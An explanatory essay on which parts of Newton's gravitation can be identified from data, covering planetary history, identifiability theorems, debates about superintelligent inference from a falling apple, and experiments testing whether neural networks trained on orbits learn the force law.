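A quantity or law is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single it out. Suppose a learner, human or machine, knew the exact position of every planet at every moment for centuries, a much better record than Tycho's. Some parts of Newton's law would still not be identifiable. Others would be identifiable only with several different orbits, or with assumptions about what kind of law to look for.

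### Masses that cancel

The Sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/r². Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration:

a = GM/r²

The planet's own mass has cancelled, so a light planet's orbit contains no information about how heavy the planet is. (A heavy planet moves the Sun noticeably, which is why Jupiter's distance departs slightly from the period law.)

Orbits alone can't separate G from M. In astronomical units and years, the Earth's orbit gives GM = 4π², or about 39.5. If the Sun and planets were twice as massive and G half as large, the planets would move exactly as they do now. This is why Newton's calculations from the orbits of moons gave only ratios of masses. The small disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits extend the method to planets without moons, but also give only ratios. Cavendish's experiment could determine G because the masses of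 his lead spheres could be found without inferring them from an orbit.

Directions alone also cannot determine the size of the solar system or the value of GM. If the solar system were twice as large and GM eight times as large, every planet would still appear in the same direction at the same time. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe the same problem in general terms. If a system's physical scale changes and the instrument's sensitivity changes to compensate, all the readings stay the same, however the experimenter pushes the system. The experimenter can resolve the ambiguity by taking a reading of something whose size is known. Astronomers did something similar in 1672, when they compared views of Mars from Paris and Cayenne, a known distance apart.

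### One orbit, many laws

A circular orbit determines the strength of the pull only at the orbit's radius. Any attractive central force with that strength at that radius fits the orbit perfectly.

Yuan and Liu compare an inverse-square force with a force that grows in proportion to distance. They choose units in which both give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1, so a body circling there at speed 1 moves identically under either law, however long we watch it. But a body released from rest at distance 2 initially accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the other.

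They also calculated how many releases it would take to tell the laws apart using an instrument with a typical error of 0.1. A single reading at time 0.4 leaves a 24.5% chance of choosing the wrong law, and 16 repetitions reduce this to 0.3%. With the circular orbit, the chance stays at 50% however many times the measurement is repeated. Reducing the chance of error to 1% takes 179 releases if the reading comes at time 0.2, but only 3 if it comes at 0.6. If the body starts from rest at a distance of about 1.03, however, a reading at time 0.6 is useless, because both laws put the body in the same place then.

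Nobody can stop a planet and release it, so astronomers have to rely on the variety of orbits that exist. If the acceleration is −k times the distance from the Sun, each coordinate of the planet's position obeys its own equation:

x″ = −kx and y″ = −ky

Both coordinates oscillate with period 2π/√k, so the planet traces an ellipse with the Sun at its centre. Every planet has the same period, whatever the size of its orbit. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun and Saturn takes 29 years, so these two planets are enough to rule out this law.

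A single planet can also rule out a force proportional to distance, if its orbit isn't circular and the learner knows its distance from the Sun. Under that force, the planet would follow an ellipse centred on the Sun and come closest to the Sun twice per revolution. Mars, whose distance varies between 1.38 and 1.67 AU, comes closest only once.

If the force points at the Sun and depends only on distance, the orbit of Mars determines its strength only between 1.38 and 1.67 AU. The six planets known to Newton cover six such bands, with a large gap between Mars and Jupiter. Comets cross the gaps, so their orbits can determine the force there. Assuming that the force is a power of the distance also fills the gaps, because one slightly elliptical orbit is then enough to find the exponent, as in Newton's argument from orbits that don't rotate.

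### When does a motion fit only one equation?

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, worked out when a recorded motion determines its equation. They assume that the learner knows the motion exactly, including its rates of change, and has already chosen which quantities may appear in the equation and which family of equations to search. The equation is then unique unless the family contains an expression that is zero throughout the recorded motion but not zero everywhere. Adding such an expression to the equation leaves the fit unchanged. The cubic polynomial that was zero at three measured distances is an example.

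The larger the family, the harder it is to get a unique answer. If the learner allows every continuous equation, the recorded values must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which no single orbit can do. If the learner allows only linear equations, the condition is much easier to meet. But uniqueness within a family doesn't make the answer true. On a circular orbit of radius 1 and speed 1, one coordinate of the planet's position is x = cos t. According to one of the theorems, exactly one linear equation relates its acceleration to its position and velocity:

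x″ = −x

This is the force that grows in proportion to distance. A program that searched only linear equations would find a provably unique law that is wrong for the Sun.

Scholl and colleagues give the example of a solitary wave, a hump that travels without changing shape. It satisfies the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, but also a much simpler equation in which any shape moves along at constant speed. They devised numerical tests for this ambiguity. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) extends these tests to noisy data, with thresholds for when there is too much noise to judge.

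*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that applies more directly to planets. If a system has a conserved quantity (one that stays constant as the system moves), a single trajectory can't determine its law, even if we assume the law is analytic, which roughly means smooth enough to write as a power series.

It's easy to see why for a planet. Its energy per kilogram,

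E = v²/2 − GM/r

never changes if only the Sun pulls on it. Call the six values for Newton's six planets E₁ to E₆, and consider the law

a = (GM/r²) [1 + c (E − E₁)(E − E₂) … (E − E₆)]

where c is any number. For each of the six planets, one of the brackets is zero, so the law agrees exactly with Newton's. A seventh planet would move differently. Perfect records of all six orbits therefore fit infinitely many laws. Taking account of the planets' pulls on one another doesn't remove the problem, because the total energy of the solar system is also constant, and there is only one solar system to watch.

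Physicists would reject the law with six brackets because they prefer simple laws that don't mention particular planets. Shumaylov and colleagues show that knowing a conservation law in advance can leave only one law that fits the data, because it narrows the family of possible laws. Some chaotic systems don't need this extra knowledge. In the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, a single trajectory passes through enough different states to determine the whole law. Shumaylov and colleagues suspect that discovery programs have looked more reliable than they are because researchers mostly test them on chaotic systems.

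Earlier work showed that one complete, noise-free trajectory identifies almost all linear differential equations. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) found in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that this guarantee weakens when many of the coefficients are zero. This is a problem because scientists usually hope to find equations with few terms.

### When the search takes too long

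Even if the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, proved that no fast method can find the underlying equations in every case unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case a large class of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, has no fast method either.

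The difficulty is a little like working out how much time has passed from two photographs of a clock that has only an hour hand. If the hand points to three in the first and four in the second, one, thirteen or twenty-five hours may have passed. A complicated system has many such hands, and only some combinations of whole turns correspond to a valid equation. Cubitt and colleagues showed how to build systems in which finding a valid combination amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle.

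The theorem assumes that the system has a finite number of states and is subject to outside noise, so its equation describes how the probabilities of the states change. It also assumes that this equation doesn't change with time and has no memory of the past, and that the experimenter has complete snapshots of the system's behaviour, correct to within some error. The theorem concerns the worst case as systems get larger, and it also has a quantum version. *The Complexity of Relating Quantum Channels to Master Equations* (2009), a companion paper, adds that it is just as hard to decide whether a memoryless equation is a reasonable description at all.

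Although Cubitt and colleagues mention the laws of celestial mechanics, their theorem is not much of an obstacle to finding them. There are only a few planets, their positions are continuous with very little noise, and astronomers observe them often enough to count every revolution. Cubitt and colleagues also give an algorithm that always finds a correct equation and is practical for small systems. Where the limit does apply, it applies to people as well as computers. Svozil and Svozil (2016), in *Induction and physical theory formation as well as universal computation*, make a similar point about a more general result. No algorithm can infer the rule behind the data in every case, but machine learning may still work on the cases that physics presents.

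### Uranus and Mercury

Astronomers have twice found that a planet didn't move as Newton's law predicted, and the right response was different each time.

By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position calculated from Newton's law, even allowing for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. Either an unknown body was disturbing it, or the law was wrong. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that gravity might depart from the inverse square at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that the law was right and calculated where the unknown body had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

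Le Verrier predicted Neptune's distance and mass less accurately than its direction. He put the planet about 36 AU from the Sun and gave it 1/9,300 of the Sun's mass, but Neptune is at 30 AU and has about 1/19,400 of the Sun's mass. A heavier planet further away would have disturbed Uranus in almost the same way during the years for which he had observations, so the data constrained the planet's direction much better than its mass or distance.

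The errors in Uranus's predicted positions did give some evidence for an unseen planet. Neptune pulled Uranus forwards along its orbit until Uranus overtook it in about 1821, and backwards afterwards. Changing how the Sun's pull depends on distance could not have had this effect, because the pull would still point at the Sun. But someone who wanted to change the law could have changed the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn as well.

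Mercury's orbit was more ambiguous. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). The pulls of the other planets explain all but 43 of them. Le Verrier, who discovered the discrepancy in 1859 and put it at 38, proposed one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit, the same kind of explanation that had worked for Uranus. Astronomers searched for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, but never confirmed one. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall changed the law instead. Newton's formula for rotating orbits gives the missing 43 arcseconds if the exponent is −2.00000016. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, also gave 43 arcseconds.

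All three explanations fit Mercury but differ for other planets. The table gives the extra rotation each implies, in arcseconds per century, after the first two are adjusted to fit Mercury.

| Explanation | Mercury | Venus | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring of matter close to the Sun | 43 | 4 | 1 |
| Exponent of −2.00000016 | 43 | 17 | 10 |
| General relativity | 43 | 9 | 4 |

So orbits could in principle decide between them, though not Mercury's alone. In practice this was hard, because the orbits of Venus and the Earth are so nearly circular that their closest points to the Sun are difficult to locate. But Hall's exponent would make the Moon's orbit rotate by an extra 138 arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out in the early 1900s.

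A program that could add bodies but not change the law would have found Neptune from the orbit of Uranus, but it would have wrongly explained Mercury's orbit with a nonexistent planet, Vulcan. One that could only change the law would have been right to do so for Mercury and wrong for Uranus. A program that could do both would need more than the misfit in a single orbit to choose between them. Galle settled the choice for Uranus by observing Neptune. For Mercury, general relativity had the advantage that nobody had adjusted it to give the unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century, since its formula uses only the speed of light, GM and the size and shape of the orbit. It also passed the test of Eddington's eclipse expedition.

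### Three frames of a falling apple

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent learner would need far less data than astronomers did. The best-known statement of this view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story and argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins receives pictures from another universe and has ten years to study each one. Its physicists infer the number of dimensions from the first picture, learn about accelerations from the third, and know roughly what to expect by the fifth.

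Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. He says that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises the probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The superintelligence might not prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, but it would have it as "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

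Measuring a falling apple's acceleration takes at least three frames. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and one pixel covers a millimetre. If the apple falls from rest, it moves about 5 mm between the first and second frames and 16 mm between the second and third. The difference, 11 pixels, is a measure of its acceleration. But the frames may not show how large a pixel is or how much time passes between frames, so the learner has the same problem of scale as an astronomer who has only directions.

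In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal calculated the gravitational attraction between two apples in such frames. Apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. According to titotal, they would move about the diameter of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. That distance is roughly ten times too small, because titotal didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but the corrected distance is still only about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. It could also push two apples together, so averaging over many videos wouldn't necessarily remove its effect.

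A video of two falling apples therefore shows them moving side by side, with no sign that they attract each other. To explain their fall by Newton's law, the learner has to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal lists simpler explanations, such as that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Even if the learner guessed that masses attract, the frames couldn't show whether the force falls off as 1/r² or 1/r³.

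General relativity is even harder to deduce. It changes the apple's acceleration by roughly one part in a billion, which shifts the apple by less than a tenth of an atom's width over three frames. titotal also revealed that the essay's apple and grass pictures were computer graphics made without simulating gravity, so nobody could have deduced relativity from them.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky's sentence is about which hypotheses the superintelligence would list. titotal considers this reading but thinks that phrases like "under direct consideration" imply a deduction, and remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation without having deduced it. The rule for revising probabilities makes the difference clear. After seeing the frames, the odds of general relativity against Newton's theory are

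(odds before the frames) × P(frames if relativity is true) / P(frames if Newton is right)

where P stands for probability. If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the frames leave the odds exactly where they were. Relativity may well be on the list, because its equations are short and a learner that prefers simple hypotheses would reach them eventually. But it could have been on the list before the camera was switched on.

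Data are evidence between two theories only where the theories make different predictions. A picture holds megabytes of information, while the equations of general relativity take up less than a kilobyte, but most of those megabytes describe things like the colour of the apple's skin. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit is not evidence about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

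He is probably right that people underestimate what careful analysis can extract. In *Eavesdropping on Aliens: A Data Decoding Challenge*, one solver decoded an unlabelled binary file and found a picture of a bismuth crystal. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, LessWrong readers solved a similar puzzle in two days, although they had two weeks. In both cases, though, the answer had a large effect on the data, and the solver who recognised the bismuth must have known what it looks like.

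titotal allows one exception, which is that the webcam might happen to record astronomical data behind the apple. A learner that could follow the planets in the background for long enough would have real evidence for an inverse-square law. To get evidence for general relativity from the same video, it would have to measure Mercury's orbit accurately enough to notice 43 arcseconds per century, and then find some way to rule out Vulcan.

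## Do neural networks trained on orbits learn gravitation?

A learner could predict the planets' positions very well without finding the inverse-square law, because Kepler's laws are enough for prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) concluded that a network that predicted orbits very well had not learned Newton's mechanics. At least three other groups published variations on the experiment in 2026, and they disagree about what went wrong.

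### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, each with at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. They ignored the planets' gravitational pull on one another and computed each planet's positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its elliptical orbit at any time.

The researchers wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, listing the star and planets at one moment, then again a week or six months later, and so on. They rounded each coordinate, which could run from −50 to 50 AU, to one of 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU (2.1 million km) wide. The network received the bins as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, like the words and parts of words that a language model reads.

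The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights, and it was trained to predict the next token. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always gives the average.) Compared with guessing that the planet had not moved, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

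### The inductive bias probe

Different methods can produce the same predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't show which method a network has learned. Vafa's group therefore tested the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of functions it favours when it learns a new task. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour functions of the system's state. For one planet and its star moving in a plane, the state consists of six numbers, which are the two masses, the two coordinates of the planet's position relative to the star, and the two components of its relative velocity.

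The test, which the researchers call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. Make up 100 small tasks. In each, the right answer at a point on an orbit is a randomly chosen weighted sum of the six numbers. Label 100 points with their answers.
2. Take a fresh copy of the trained network for each task and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on those 100 examples.
3. Ask all 100 copies for their answers at the same set of new points.
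4. For each pair of new points, measure how close together the copies' answers are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly, and compare the results.

If two planets in different systems have nearly the same six numbers at some moment, any weighted sum of those numbers will be nearly the same for both. A copy of a Newtonian network should therefore give them nearly the same answer, whatever the task. If the planets' states are very different, the answers should usually differ. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because many functions fit 100 examples.

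The transformer did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The probe tests for the state, not the force law. If gravity fell off as 1/r³, the state would be the same six numbers, so a network could pass the probe after learning the wrong law. But a network that fails the probe isn't generalising in terms of the quantities that any such law would need.

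Results from networks trained on the board game Othello suggest that a network trained on orbits may instead keep only the information it needs to predict a planet's next position. The Othello networks' top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues applied the probe, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

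### Five formulas for one force

The researchers also tested directly whether the transformer could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, labelling 1% of the points with the true force, which came to at most about ten points per planet. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. The transformer's predictions for the remaining points were poor, and many of the predicted forces pointed the wrong way.

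They then fine-tuned it to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They gave 1,000 of its predictions on other systems, along with the true masses and distances, to PySR, the symbolic regression program, and did this five times with different points. Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Sample | Formula that PySR found for the force |
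|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, an oracle made predictions by looking up the two labelled points whose states were most similar to the new one. PySR recovered m₁m₂/r² from the oracle's predictions all five times.

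Vafa's group concludes that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes beyond what the experiment shows. The five samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Because that network computes one function, the five formulas mainly show that no short formula described the function well. The function clearly wasn't Newton's law, but there is no evidence that the network contains five separate laws.

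An appendix describes a smaller test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star at the origin, with the force at ten of them labeled "Outcome". The prompt didn't mention forces. The models had to fill in the other 440 outcomes. Their answers were mostly poor, and symbolic regression didn't find Newton's law in them.

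The task is easy for someone who guesses what the outcomes are. In the example prompt, one labelled point is at (−26.06, −7.01) with an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the outcome by r² gives 0.0212, and dividing this by r² at any other point gives the missing outcome. All three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so they failed to identify where it applied. The test was small, though, and newer models have replaced all three.

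### Was it a fair test?

The state includes the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass cancels out of its own motion. The transformer could have inferred the mass only from how the planet moves its star, and rounding removes most of that movement. Jupiter moves the Sun by 0.005 AU, about a third of a bin, and the Earth moves it by about one five-thousandth of a bin. Among the simulated planets, only the heaviest on wide orbits could have moved their stars by a whole bin. So for nearly all the planets, the oracle received a mass that no model could have inferred from the transformer's input.

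This matters more for some of the tests than for others:

- In the solar system test, the forces on each orbit were scaled to a maximum of 1, which removes the masses. The answer depends only on the positions of the planet and the Sun, and rounding changes the Earth's distance by less than 1%. The transformer had all the information it needed and still failed.
- In the probe, the planet's mass probably counts for very little. It is at most 0.001 in solar masses, while positions run to tens of AU, so it hardly affects a weighted sum unless the researchers rescaled the numbers.
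- In the test that produced the five formulas, the mass matters a great deal. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, and the force varies with them. The researchers labelled two points in every test system, which is enough to work out m₁m₂ for that system. But to use those labels, the network had to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems.

Another version of the experiment used two bodies of comparable mass, both moving around their common centre of gravity. The sizes of the two orbits give the ratio of the masses, and together with the period they give the sum. The results were much the same. The formula this time was m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance, but exponentially instead of with the inverse square, and it leaves out m₂. The masses could be worked out from these orbits, so missing information about mass doesn't explain the whole failure.

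Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closest to raising the objection about mass. They trained similar networks on 100,000 systems with one planet each. They note that the input tokens didn't include masses or velocities, and that the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on mass. They leave the question of how the force's size varies with mass to further tests. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, their plain network scored 0.337 for direction, where 1 means that every predicted force points the right way. Their best variant used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how each body's internal representation changes over time. It scored 0.544, the score it would get if every predicted force were about 57° off. Since the correct direction is always from the planet to the star, the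 missing masses can't explain these errors either.

A more serious objection is that learning Newton's law would not have improved the transformer's predictions. Its training data came from Kepler's equation and ignored the pull between planets, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Newton's law improves on Kepler's laws by accounting for that pull and by explaining both the Moon's orbit and a stone's fall, but neither was relevant to the training data. A network that had learned Kepler's laws perfectly would have predicted every sequence as accurately as the rounding allowed.

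The rounding also made the force hard to use. Over three weekly positions, the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 AU, or one bin. For Saturn the bend is about a hundredth of a bin. A network can't read a pull that small from the latest few positions, so it has to use a long stretch of the orbit, and fitting a curve is a natural way to do that. (At six-month intervals, Saturn's path bends by about eight bins, but the Earth goes halfway round the Sun between one position and the next.)

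Vafa's group wanted to know whether learning to predict sequences by itself leads a network to Newton's mechanics, and in this case it didn't. That result stands, but it is weaker evidence about what a transformer would learn from data that Kepler's laws couldn't explain.

### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to repair the transformer without building any physics into it. They first examined the trained network that Vafa's group had released. It represents each token, here a coordinate bin, as a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The best weighted sum of these numbers predicted the bins' true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the coordinates recovered this way, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds.

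They think this ruins any chance of learning the force, which depends on distance, but that may be too strong. The network predicted positions extremely well, so it must have had good information about them in some form, and the researchers concede that the map could be stored in a way that a weighted sum doesn't reveal. In their experiments with simple waves, using fewer bins was the most effective way to improve the map. Halving the number of bins reduced 1 − R² by a factor of about 2.5.

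A more natural solution is to drop the bins and have the network predict coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu's group attributes this to small errors that built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, predicting numbers beat predicting bins at every dataset size they tried.

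Even so, the network learned something like Kepler's mechanics rather than Newton's. The researchers then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They checked how well weighted sums of the network's internal activations (the outputs of its units) could reproduce either the force on the planet or the size and shape of its elliptical orbit.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
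|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So a network that sees a long stretch of the orbit fits an ellipse to it, and a network that sees only two positions calculates a force. It's easy to see why. If a planet is at r₀ and then r₁, and Δt is the time between positions, its next position is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration a. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse.

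The smooth coordinates and the noise would suit many problems that have nothing to do with planets, but the limit of two positions relies on physics. Liu and colleagues chose it because, in Newton's mechanics, the future depends only on current position and velocity. If bodies moved at a speed proportional to the force, as they do through thick mud, one position would be enough.

The longer contexts predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who didn't know Newton's mechanics and used Hosu's test on held-back data to choose the context length would therefore have selected the network that fits ellipses.

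The repaired network also had an easier problem. In the simulations, GM was always 1, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and the masses in Newton's law played no part in the result. If the star's mass had varied, as it did in the original experiment, the network would have needed at least three positions to work out the acceleration, instead of two.

### Reading the force from a frozen network

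Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, think that the original transformer had learned a good deal about gravitation and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the experiment, but froze the network's weights after training and fitted a single weighted sum of its activations to the force. They tested this sum on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range and compared it with other methods.

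| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the frozen network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They also found that fine-tuning shifted the weights in the network's deeper layers by about 10%. It made information about the planet's speed and distance harder to read from those layers but left information about mass intact. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data. The solar system has only one star, so the star's mass never varies, and a network can fit a few labels from such a narrow set by using shortcuts.

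This is a plausible account of the solar system test, but it doesn't explain the five formulas, because the original researchers fine-tuned the network for the test that produced them on 9,000 systems whose stars had different masses.

Internò and colleagues make a good general point about fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can also err in the other direction, by making a network seem to have learned physics that it hadn't. Their networks had failed to learn the physics of simulated supernovae, and the frozen readout gave an error of 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18.3% because the networks learned the answer during the test.

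Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is much weaker. PySR's best formula for the frozen readout was

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where the sine is a leftover term that the researchers regard as noise. At a distance of 10, the first term is only 0.001, so even a small sine would swamp it. They also list two simpler formulas. One is 1/(1/r + 1.16), which grows with distance, and the other also grows with distance over much of the range. The force isn't proportional to either mass in any of the three. On the real solar system, the readout's correlation for Venus fell to about 0.4, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

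The correlation of 0.91 isn't strong evidence of a force law either. It corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu's group got an R² of about 0.9 for the force from the network that fitted ellipses. An ellipse's size and period give GM, and GM and the planet's current distance give its acceleration, so a network that had learned only Kepler's laws would hold most of the information a readout needs to estimate the force.

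A network can contain information about a physical quantity before it has learned anything. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) found quantities in networks with random weights that had correlations of up to 0.908 with a pendulum's energy. Bao's readouts were more flexible than a weighted sum, so this result isn't directly comparable with those of Internò's group. But the group's baselines don't include an untrained network, which would have been useful.

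Testing the networks on a planet that is struck halfway through its orbit would distinguish the two kinds better than a readout does. After the collision, a network that predicts from the last two positions would soon be right again, while one that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions would be wrong until the positions from before the collision had dropped out of its context. Liu's group expects Newtonian networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but calls this speculation.

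### Pendulums on video and tables of equations

In the main experiment, Bao trained a network to predict video from 204 short clips of a swinging pendulum, without giving it any angles, speeds or energies. A pendulum without friction keeps the same energy throughout a clip, so Bao searched the network's activations for any quantity that stayed constant during a clip but differed between clips. In all three trained networks, the search found a quantity whose correlation with energy was about 0.97. In networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, the correlation was below 0.1.

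Bao then checked whether this quantity affected the network's predictions. When the network continued a clip without seeing further frames, the quantity drifted from its starting value. Pulling it back at every step reduced the error in the predicted frames by about 3%, while similar corrections based on random quantities typically increased the error by about 54%. The effect is small, and in one of the three networks some random corrections worked better. But this is better evidence than a readout alone, because it shows that the quantity affects the network's predictions.

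Hosu's own proposal starts from a table rather than from orbits or video. Tabular foundation models, a recent kind of neural network, suit this proposal well. They are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial, and can then fill in missing values in a new table without further training. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, using tables generated from 316 physics equations, including the Feynman equations used for AI Feynman.

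Within the range of the data, the tabular models generally predicted better than six conventional methods, even after the conventional ones were tuned. Outside that range, the differences narrowed because all the methods tended to fail. When the researchers gave the models 200 exact readings from a damped oscillation and had them predict the rest, all four models' predictions stopped oscillating within about half a period and settled to a constant.

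The models also showed no sign of using physical units, from which the exponent in Newton's law can be worked out without any data. Tenachi and colleagues checked the lists of real tables used to train two of the models and found none whose numerical answers came from a formula. They suggest training on tables with formula-generated answers to test whether the models can learn physics.

### What each test counts as learning the law

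Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for several achievements.

| Test | What counts as learning the law | What the test doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting positions | Future positions are accurate | Anything beyond Kepler's laws |
| Inductive bias probe | New tasks generalise according to masses, positions and velocities | Which force law holds |
| Fine-tuning on forces | A few labels are enough for the network to apply m₁m₂/r² | Whether the network had any notion of force before the labels |
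| Readout from activations | A weighted sum of activations gives the force | Whether the network uses the force to predict |
| Correcting the pendulum network | Holding an energy-like quantity constant improves predictions | Any formula for the motion |
| Tables of physics equations | Predictions stay accurate outside the range of the data | Who chose the columns |

The transformer from Vafa's group passed the first test but failed the second and third. The repaired network, with a context of two positions, did very well on the fourth test, but only for a single value of GM. A network with Newton's laws of motion built in can do more, though how much people have to build in is a separate question.

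In every test involving forces, the researchers used Newton's law, which they already knew, to calculate the labels for fine-tuning and to choose what to look for in the activations. Liu's group acknowledges this limitation and suggests a second program to search a network's activations for simple relationships and write them as equations. Without something like this, an astronomer in 1680 could have had the repaired network, with an accurate value for the force somewhere in its activations, and not known it was there.

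## How much physics must be built in before a program recovers the law?

The transformers trained on orbits had almost no mechanics built in, and symbolic regression never extracted Newton's formula from them. Other programs have recovered known laws, including the law of gravitation, but all of them started with more help. Some had little beyond well-chosen data columns and a preference for simple formulas, while one had two of Newton's laws of motion built in.

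### BACON and the period law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley began developing in the late 1970s. It shares its name with the philosopher who wanted science to begin with observations. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, set out the three rules it used to relate two quantities:

1. If the two rise together, compute their ratio.
2. If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
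3. If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always does.

BACON treats each ratio or product as a new column and applies the rules again. The table below shows this for the distances D (in AU) and periods P (in years) that Newton listed in the *Principia*.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.610 | 0.625 | 1.006 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.003 |
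| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.197 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.277 | 0.998 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.46 | 0.323 | 3.070 | 0.991 |

D and P rise together, so the first rule divides them to give D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies the two to give D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule multiplies these to give D³/P², which stays within 1% of 1. The program reaches Kepler's period law in three steps, as long as someone has set its tolerance to about 1%.

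Finding Kepler's law from the data doesn't require any knowledge of astronomy. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received the planets' distances and periods without knowing what the numbers measured. Four of them found the law and a fifth came very close. Like BACON, they mostly searched through possible functions.

Albrecht Heeffer, a historian and philosopher of science at Ghent University, is much less impressed. As Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the first version of BACON worked on three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its makers admitted that they had contrived these figures to fit the law exactly. A quadratic also passes through all three points:

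P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

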